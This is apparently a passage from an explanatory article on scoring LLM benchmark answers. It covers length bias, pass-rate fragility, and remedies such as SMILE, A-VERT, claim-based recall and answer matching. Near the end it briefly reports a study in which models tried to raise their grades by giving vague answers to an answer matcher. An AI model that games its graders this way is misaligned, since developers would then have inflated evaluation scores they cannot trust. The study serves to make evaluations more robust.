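Rankings by pass rate are more fragile than rankings by average score, because shifting every model's scores by the same amount can change the order. Suppose the pass mark is 0.80. Half of model A's answers score 0.96 and half 0.72, while all of model B's score 0.82. If a change to the reference answers then lowers every score by 0.05, A's pass rate stays at 50% while B's falls from 100% to 0%. A has the higher average both before and after the change.

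| | Average, A | Average, B | Pass rate, A | Pass rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.84 | 0.82 | 50% | 100% |
| After the change | 0.79 | 0.77 | 50% | 0% |

A has the higher average by the same margin before and after the change. By pass rate, B is far ahead before the change and far behind after it. Real scores are less tightly bunched than B's, but any model with many answers just above the threshold is at risk of a similar drop in pass rate. The threshold alone can also matter a lot. In the study by Santilli and colleagues, the agreement between cosine scores and people was 0 at a threshold of 0.9 and about 0.48 at 0.4.

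Comparing two versions of one model is often safer than comparing different models, because both versions usually write in a similar style and the bias cancels. The bias no longer cancels when the update changes the length of the answers. Most evidence on this comes from LLM judges, which tend to favour longer answers, but an embedding score would have the same problem, often favouring shorter answers instead.

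*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. When only the requested answer length changed, one model's win rate varied from 23% to 29%, even though AlpacaEval had already corrected these rates for length. A developer could easily mistake a six-point rise caused by length for an improvement in the answers.

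Sometimes a method still ranks first after scores are corrected for length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compared four ways of training a model on Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark scored by LLM judges. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the correction lowered the score of the paper's own method from 20.4 to 17.3. That was still the highest of the four corrected scores, but its 0.4-point lead over the next method, at 16.9, was much smaller than the 3.1 points removed by the correction.

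Whether these effects change a ranking can also depend on the grader. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) compared Google's Gemma model with a version in which researchers had removed internal signals associated with empathy. GPT-4o rated the altered version 0.40 points lower on how well it understood people's feelings. Adjusting for length and prompt reduced the difference to 0.13, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Scores from a separate classifier that didn't favour long answers were still lower for the altered version after the same adjustment. The altered version was probably less empathetic, but GPT-4o's unadjusted ratings exaggerated the difference.

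These corrections treat length as a step between the model and its score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which introduced AlpacaEval's correction, fits a regression with separate terms for the model and for the difference in length, then sets the length term to zero. This estimates which answer the judge would prefer if both were equally long. If the new version writes more because it now includes a necessary explanation, the estimate leaves out part of the improvement.

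*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction also requires every model to give some short answers and some long ones, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. One of the paper's retrained models wrote answers 1,883 characters longer on average than the original model. If the original almost never writes answers as long as the retrained model's, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how the original's long answers would have scored.

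## How can a benchmark detect and reduce these effects?

Benchmark designers can measure how much length, emphasis and order affect their scores by scoring several versions of the same answer. If the effects are too large, they can expand the reference answers, compare each answer with wrong answers as well as right ones, check one claim at a time, or have a language model grade the answers.

### A test with rewrites and near-copies

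The designers start with about 100 questions and write one correct answer to each, worded a little differently from the reference answer. They then rewrite that answer three times without changing its meaning, once to make it longer, once to change the emphasis and once to reorder the sentences. They also write a near-copy with one wrong fact, and score all five versions against the reference answer. Here are some hypothetical scores for the Vasa question.

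| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Original correct answer | 0.95 |
| Longer | 0.86 |
| Different emphasis | 0.92 |
| Different order | 0.94 |
| Original answer with the wrong year | 0.93 |

The correct answers score from 0.86 to 0.95, a spread of 0.09, but getting the year wrong lowers the score by only 0.02. No threshold could accept all four correct answers and reject the wrong one.

The designers can average the spread and the drop over all questions. They should also report how often the near-copy beats each kind of rewrite, because averages can be misleading, as they were with Adeola's retrained encoder. With 100 questions, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

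It also helps to put the same wrong fact into the longer rewrite. If that version scored 0.84, the error would lower the score by 0.02 in both the short and the long answer. The scorer would then be equally sensitive to the error at both lengths, and the main problem would be the penalty for length. Without this version, wording and meaning would change together, which is the weakness Frias found in comparisons of reversals with restatements.

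A language model can do the rewriting. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) includes prompts for this, with instructions not to omit information or alter the meaning. People still need to check the results, since a model that lengthens a text often adds claims. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six computer science students compared 250 lengthened answers with the originals and rated how well each one preserved the facts on a five-point scale.

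Simple programs can make some of the versions without a language model. *BabelJudge* (2026) shuffles sentences, appends repeated ones and changes numbers by random amounts. These edits rely only on spaces, sentence endings and digits, so the same code works in every language the benchmark covers. *BabelJudge* counts shuffled and padded answers as worse than the originals because it tests whether judges detect poor writing. In a benchmark that measures only correctness, these answers should score the same as the originals, unless shuffling has changed the meaning or made it unclear what a pronoun refers to.

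*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) provides software that runs a similar test on LLM judges. It generates edits that should change the judge's verdict, along with paraphrases, format changes, and longer and shorter versions that shouldn't. These pairs aren't specific to LLM judges, so designers could also use them to test an embedding scorer.

### Floors, lengths and human grades

A spread of 0.09 is easier to interpret next to the floor, which is the score the benchmark's shuffled answers get. If the floor is 0.15, the original answer in the table scores 0.80 above it. Added length then lowers the score by 11% of that 0.80 range, compared with 2.5% for the wrong year. If the floor were 0.75, the same two changes would lower the score by 45% and 10% of the range.

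Designers should also publish each model's average answer length next to its score. If the ranking closely follows length, as it did for BERTScore precision in the AskReddit study, they can test the link between length and score with length regression and random pairing. To test whether length is also linked to changes in score over time, they can use a length-only placebo like Liu and Shu's.

None of these checks shows whether the scores agree with people's judgments of correctness. Testing that requires people to grade a sample of real answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that graders spent more than a minute on each answer, often using web searches and calculators. At that rate, two people grading 200 answers each would need about seven hours in total.

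The sample should include enough answers from each model to compare the scorer's errors on wordy and terse answers. If the scorer misgrades 10% of a model's answers, a sample of 50 measures that rate to within about 8 percentage points, and a sample of 200 to within about 4. Small samples can therefore reveal a large bias against one model, but can't determine the order of closely scored models at the top of a leaderboard.

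### Expanding short reference answers

A one-word reference answer matches a full-sentence answer poorly, even when the full-sentence answer is correct. *SMILE*, a scorer that Salesforce researchers published in November 2025, uses a small language model to expand each reference answer into a sentence. Given the question "What is the Conversion Rate for Event?" and the reference answer "8", the model writes "The conversion rate of an event is 8". The expansion depends only on the question and the reference answer, so a benchmark can reuse it for every model it tests.

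SMILE combines a sentence score with a keyword score. Write a for the model's answer, r for the original reference answer and r̃ for the expanded one. Let sim be the cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings, rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. Then

$$s_{\text{sentence}} = \text{sim}(a,\tilde r) \qquad s_{\text{keyword}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\text{match}(a,r) + \max_i \text{sim}(a_i, r)\Big)$$

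The match term is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer literally and 0 if it doesn't. The aᵢ are short word sequences from the answer, and the formula keeps the one closest to the reference answer. The final score is a weighted average:

$$w\,s_{\text{sentence}} + (1-w)\,s_{\text{keyword}}$$

The paper sets w to 0.3. Its printed formula also multiplies this average by one half, which must be a mistake, because the paper gives the score's range as 0 to 1 and halving the average would cap the score at 0.5.

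Suppose the question is when the Vasa sank and the reference answer is "1628". A correct sentence might get a sentence score of 0.95 and a keyword score of 1, for a total of 0.99. If two sentences of background lower the sentence score to 0.85, the total falls only to 0.96. A sentence with the year 1728 might get a sentence score of 0.94, but it has no literal match. If its closest word sequence has a similarity of 0.90, its keyword score is 0.45 and its total is 0.60. The wrong year now lowers the total far more than the added length does.

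The keyword score also has weaknesses. An answer that lists every year from 1600 to 1700 gets full keyword marks because it contains "1628", and so does "The Vasa did not sink in 1628". A correct synonym has no literal match, so it loses the same 0.35 as a wrong answer and can score at most 0.65. The method also depends on short reference answers, since few correct answers would contain the 16-word Vasa reference answer word for word.

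To test SMILE, the researchers graded 225 answers themselves, 25 from each of nine datasets of questions about texts, images and videos. They calculated the Pearson correlation between these grades and each scorer's results, using both the original and the expanded reference answers.

| Scorer | Original references | Expanded references |
|---|---|---|
| SMILE | 0.761 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.683 | 0.784 |
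| Cosine similarity | 0.486 | 0.358 |
| BERTScore | 0.382 | 0.324 |

These averages over the nine datasets count negative correlations as positive. With the signs kept, the average correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.36 for cosine similarity and from 0.38 to 0.27 for BERTScore.

Expanding the reference answers therefore made ordinary embedding scores worse on average, although it brought the lengths closer together. This is probably because expanded reference answers and wrong answers both repeat the question's words, so a single wrong word affects the score less. In one of the paper's examples, an answer saying that a picture contains no bowl scored too high against a reference sentence saying that it contains one.

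The effect varied greatly between datasets. The correlation for cosine similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.81 on questions about short animated clips, but fell from 0.66 to 0.20 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several texts. These figures are rough because with 25 answers per dataset, a measured correlation of 0.5 could easily reflect a true value anywhere from 0.13 to 0.75.

There is little evidence for the paper's claim that SMILE surpasses GPT-4o. The two perform almost equally with expanded reference answers. With the original answers, most of GPT-4o's deficit comes from one dataset, on which its correlation was 0.29. Without that dataset, SMILE's average correlation is 0.75 and GPT-4o's is 0.73.

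Sentence embeddings also contribute little to SMILE's performance. The keyword score alone reached a correlation of 0.782, and the sentence score alone reached 0.415. (The paper's table swaps these labels, but its text and its test of different weights fit only this reading.) Adding the sentence score to the keyword score raised the correlation by less than 0.01. It helped more on questions about images and videos, but lowered the result on questions about texts.

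SMILE's main attraction is its low cost. Expanding the reference answers takes a model with 3 billion parameters and less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the encoder runs on an ordinary processor. Grading one version of a video model with GPT-4o cost about $12. SMILE cost almost nothing and ranked the same version higher as GPT-4o did, but there were only two versions, so the chance of agreeing at random was 50%.

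### Comparing the answer with wrong answers too

A-VERT, a scorer that Aguirre and colleagues published in October 2025, compares the model's answer with a group of correct candidate answers and a group of incorrect ones. It marks the answer correct if the most similar candidate is in the correct group, so it doesn't use a pass threshold.

This method should be less sensitive to length than a threshold, because extra text lowers the similarity to both groups. Suppose an answer has k sentences with embeddings v₁ to vₖ, each of length 1, and their average is μ. Only the first sentence answers the question, and the others are equally close to the right candidate r and the wrong candidate w. Then

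$$\cos(r,\mu)-\cos(w,\mu) = \frac{\cos(r,v_1)-\cos(w,v_1)}{k\,\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

Added text that is equally close to both candidates shrinks the margin but can't change the verdict, because the margin's sign doesn't depend on k. In a four-sentence answer whose sentences have pairwise cosines of 0.5, a margin of 0.02 shrinks to 0.006. If the added sentences are even slightly closer to the wrong candidate, they can decide the result. This is a risk with multiple-choice questions, because models often discuss the wrong options before choosing one.

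Aguirre and colleagues reduce this risk by adding candidates that resemble real answers. Besides the bare option, each group includes phrasings such as "Therefore, the correct answer is option B" and a longer text that labels each option correct or incorrect. These additions improved results whenever the researchers used them.

A-VERT was tested on 16,380 answers that three language models gave to multiple-choice questions and small reasoning puzzles, with human labels as the standard. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a cross-encoder rather than an embedding model, had the best balanced accuracy, 0.956. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

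| Model that compares the texts | Balanced accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reranker | 0.956 | 1% | 8% |
| Best embedding model | 0.847 | 18% | 13% |
| Smallest embedding model | 0.742 | 37% | 15% |

The last two columns are calculated from the recall and balanced accuracy in the paper. Even the best embedding model rejected almost one correct answer in five, so including wrong candidates is not enough on its own to make embeddings a reliable grader. The paper also gives the embedding comparison as 1 minus the cosine, which would favour the least similar candidate. Presumably the researchers used the cosine itself, since the results are far better than chance.

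A-VERT is harder to use with free-text questions that have no wrong options. For the puzzles, Aguirre and colleagues took wrong candidates from the code that generates the questions, which lists every possible name and place. Most benchmarks have no such list, so someone would have to write the wrong candidates, and an error nobody anticipated might still be closest to the right answer. The near-copies from the paired test would make good candidates because they differ from the right answer only in the key fact, although Aguirre and colleagues didn't try this.

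A reranker needs more computation as the number of candidates grows because it processes the answer again for each one, while an embedding model processes each answer once and compares it with stored candidates. With five phrasings per option, a reranker needs 20 passes for a question with four options and 50 for one with ten. All the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The gap between the options' scores gives a rough measure of confidence, so designers could send close cases to a person or a stronger model.

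### Checking one claim at a time

Instead of comparing whole texts, a scorer can list the facts in the reference answer and check whether the model's answer states each one. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI assistants recall facts about groups of people, calculates recall in this way. A language model decides which reference facts the answer contains in any wording, and counts the answer's additional factual points. If the reference answer has G facts and the model's answer has H of them plus E additional points, then

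$$R = \frac{H}{G} \qquad P = \frac{H}{H+E}$$

F1 combines the two as before. The Vasa reference answer has three facts: the ship sank in 1628, it was top-heavy, and a gust tipped it over.

| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, different emphasis or different order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adds that salvagers raised the wreck in 1961 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Says that the ship sank in 1728 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

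The three rewrites get full marks because the formulas contain no term for length, emphasis or order. The wrong year lowers recall by a third whether the answer has 16 words or 160. But precision still counts a true addition as an error, so a benchmark of correctness should report recall separately and check whether additional claims are true.

How the facts are weighted can bring emphasis back into the score. If the gust were split into two facts, that there was a gust and that the ship tipped over, the wrong year would lower recall by only a quarter. Importance labels make the weighting explicit. In the 2025 question-answering track of TREC, an annual evaluation by the US standards institute NIST, GPT-4.1 checks each answer for short facts called nuggets. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), a nugget is "vital" if a full answer requires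 it and "okay" if it is only helpful. The track scores answers on vital nuggets, and in one version of the evaluation NIST's assessors edit the nuggets by hand. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes finer grades of importance, based on how many assessors consider a nugget vital. For a question about the main cause of the Vasa's sinking, the vital nugget could be "the main cause was that the ship was top-heavy".

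Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether it matters which text the judge splits into claims. The judge labeled each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference answer. Zhang compared four prompts on 400 answers from each of three datasets. The table gives GPT-4.1's results on two of the datasets, ASQA and TruthfulQA. ASQA's questions are ambiguous, so each reference answer covers several readings. Half of the ASQA answers tested left out some of those readings. Half of the TruthfulQA answers were false, typically common misconceptions.

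| Text that the judge splits | Accuracy, ASQA | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | Tokens per ASQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72.0% | 96.8% | 410 |
| The model's answer | 56.5% | 97.8% | 475 |
| The reference answer | 93.3% | 97.3% | 526 |
| Both | 80.3% | 98.0% | 701 |

On ASQA, splitting only the model's answer into claims was worse than not splitting at all. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so a judge that checks only those claims can miss what the answer leaves out. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split only the model's answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference answer. The other judges showed the same pattern.

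The answers used in the test limit what it shows about length and wording. All the fully supported answers were exact copies of the reference answer, so Zhang didn't test whether the judges accept correct rewordings. A program made the incomplete answers by cutting the list of facts in half. In a smaller test with answers written by a language model, splitting the reference answer led the judge to call most of the supposedly complete answers incomplete. Nobody had checked that those answers were complete, but the method may be too strict for benchmarks that accept a reasonable answer with a detail missing.

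Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, tested claim-based scoring on answers with more natural wording. One answer in their examples calls the film director Federico Fellini "Il Maestro", and another spells a director's surname differently from the reference. Their program splits both texts into facts and replaces pronouns with names. For each reference fact, it finds possible matches by word overlap and asks a language model whether any of them states the fact. If none does, it looks for more candidates by cosine similarity and asks again. The program uses embeddings only to choose which facts to compare, so a high cosine similarity alone doesn't count as a match.

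The table shows how well three methods found matching facts, measured by F1.

| Method | Lists of names with evidence (QAMPARI) | Paragraphs by experts (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| One prompt with all the facts, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Gemini did considerably better when it checked facts separately. When it had all the facts in one prompt, it often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to a fact in the answer. But the results are still poor for paragraphs, where emphasis and order vary most. Both language models are old, and current ones would probably do better. The researchers used another language model, Llama 3.3, to label matches as right or wrong. Its labels had agreed well with their own on two samples of 80 pairs.

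Splitting text into claims seems to be the easier part. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 texts. One claim was wrong, 13 were hard to understand out of context, and the model had missed three others. *DecMetrics* (2025) automates part of this check by testing whether the claims together imply the original text.

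Differences in claim size can also cause matching errors. A claim that combines two facts may not match either fact on its own. *PaperTrail* (2026) extracts smaller claims than its reference sets contain, and warns that this makes its measured precision too low. It also counts two claims as matching if the cosine between their embeddings is above 0.9. Comparing individual claims removes the effects of length and sentence order on the whole answer, but the embedding match can still accept a wrong fact.

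LongRecall takes 3.5 to 5 seconds per answer, so grading 5,000 answers one at a time would take five to seven hours. Zhang's method needs only one call per answer and used 28% more tokens on ASQA than grading without splitting.

### Asking a language model to match the answers

The simplest alternative is to give a language model the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and ask whether the two answers match. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching. Matching is easier than judging without a reference answer, because the language model doesn't have to work out the correct answer itself.

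Chandak and colleagues tested language models as graders with and without reference answers. The models graded answers to difficult mathematics problems, for which a program can determine the correct grade. Agreement with the correct grades was measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answers and 0.98 with them. Qwen3-1.7B, which is about 400 times smaller, scored 0.97 with them.

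On science and general-knowledge questions, small matchers agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. The tested models also ranked much the same with three different matchers. Matching cost little, because most of the expense of a benchmark comes from generating the answers. However, Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single correct answer, which removed more than half of the original multiple-choice questions. Their results don't cover summaries or explanations that could reasonably include different facts.

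*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether LLM judges give longer answers higher scores, using about 3,500 questions and four matchers. Two models answered each question once in three or four sentences and again in 10 to 15. The longer answers didn't score higher, and often scored lower. Vague answers that named several possibilities didn't score higher either. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, a small matcher that accepted nearly everything on one set of questions.

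This is good evidence that a model can't easily raise its score by writing more, but weaker evidence that matchers ignore length. The longer answers were new answers, not rewrites of the short ones, so they may have contained more mistakes. The matchers may also have marked down correct answers for being long, a fault that embedding scores share. Scoring short and long versions of the same answer would separate these explanations.

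Khatore and colleagues also found that yes-or-no verdicts were harder to manipulate than scores from 0 to 1. For example, when GPT-4.1 mini gave vague answers to one set of questions and also graded them, the manipulation succeeded 3.8% of the time with yes-or-no verdicts and 34.9% with continuous scores. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 counted as a success on the continuous scale, whereas a yes-or-no verdict had to reverse.

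Judges that compare two answers without a reference answer vary more in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* tested five of them on pairs in which one answer was padded. Three clearly preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was almost neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. The language of the answers also matters. In *The Veln(ia)s is in the Details* (2025), models with about 70 billion parameters reliably matched short answers in Latvian and Lithuanian, but some smaller ones were less reliable.

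LLM judges are also sensitive to the wording of their instructions. In October 2026, Subasic, Levert and colleagues measured this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* with five versions of each grading prompt, which people had confirmed asked for the same task. When judges rated the correctness of answers from 1 to 5, agreement between prompts (Fleiss' kappa) averaged 0.47 over five judge models, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-OSS 120B. Repeating a single prompt gave 0.89, and people who worked from the different versions reached 0.80.

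Some of the disagreement may be minor, because this kappa counts a 4 versus a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 versus a 5. But when Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by the correctness of their answers on SQuAD v2, the models' ranks also changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to last. Each ranking used only 100 answers, and the four models may have been close in quality, so rankings should be more stable on a benchmark with thousands of answers and larger gaps between models.

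Subasic and colleagues recommend running all five prompts and accepting a rating only if more than half agree. On three datasets with human ratings, this raised the correlation with those ratings from 0.42–0.49 for the usual prompt to 0.55–0.63. Some of the gain came from dropping the answers on which the prompts disagreed, which were probably the hardest. When the researchers kept those answers and averaged their ratings, the correlations were 0.51–0.61. None of the three datasets tests factual correctness.

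Five prompts cost five times as much as one. A small classifier that predicts which answers need more than one prompt reduced this to about twice the cost of one. For yes-or-no questions, the usual prompt already agreed with the majority 94.7% of the time, compared with 44% for rating scales. These yes-or-no questions were about conversation quality, but the result is another reason to ask a matcher for a simple verdict. Designers should publish the exact prompt and model version with the scores.

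### Which remedy suits which benchmark?

The table compares the four remedies. Where no study has tested an effect, the entry gives what the method's design implies.

| Remedy | Length | Emphasis and order | Wrong facts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SMILE* | Small effect if the reference answer is a word or phrase | Small effect on the keyword score | Detects a missing keyword, but not a negation | One expansion per question, then a small encoder |
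| A-VERT with a reranker | Affects both groups, so it mostly cancels | Should mostly cancel too | Detects errors that resemble a listed wrong answer | About 20 to 50 passes through a small model per multiple-choice answer |
| Claims from the reference answer | No direct effect on recall | Depend on which claims the designers list and how they weight them | Detects them as missing claims | One call to a language model per answer, or several |
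| Answer matching | Longer answers don't gain, but may lose | Unknown | Near human level for short answers | One short call, or five to guard against the prompt's wording |

For one-word reference answers, a small answer matcher is usually the best choice. It accepts synonyms, rejects answers like "not in 1628" more reliably than a keyword search, and needs little compute. SMILE makes sense when even that is too much compute, for example when developers grade thousands of answers after every training run. A-VERT suits multiple-choice questions because these already include wrong answers.

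For paragraph-length reference answers like the one about the Vasa, splitting the reference into claims deals with length, emphasis and order most directly. It also shows which fact an answer got wrong. Someone has to check the list of claims, but only once for each question. An encoder fine-tuned on facts would take less compute to run, although Adeola's attempt at fine-tuning made the encoder worse at other tasks.

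A new scorer can bring new biases, so designers should run the paired test on it too. This matters most for emphasis and sentence order, because none of the studies of these four remedies checked whether a correct answer keeps its score when only its emphasis or sentence order changes.
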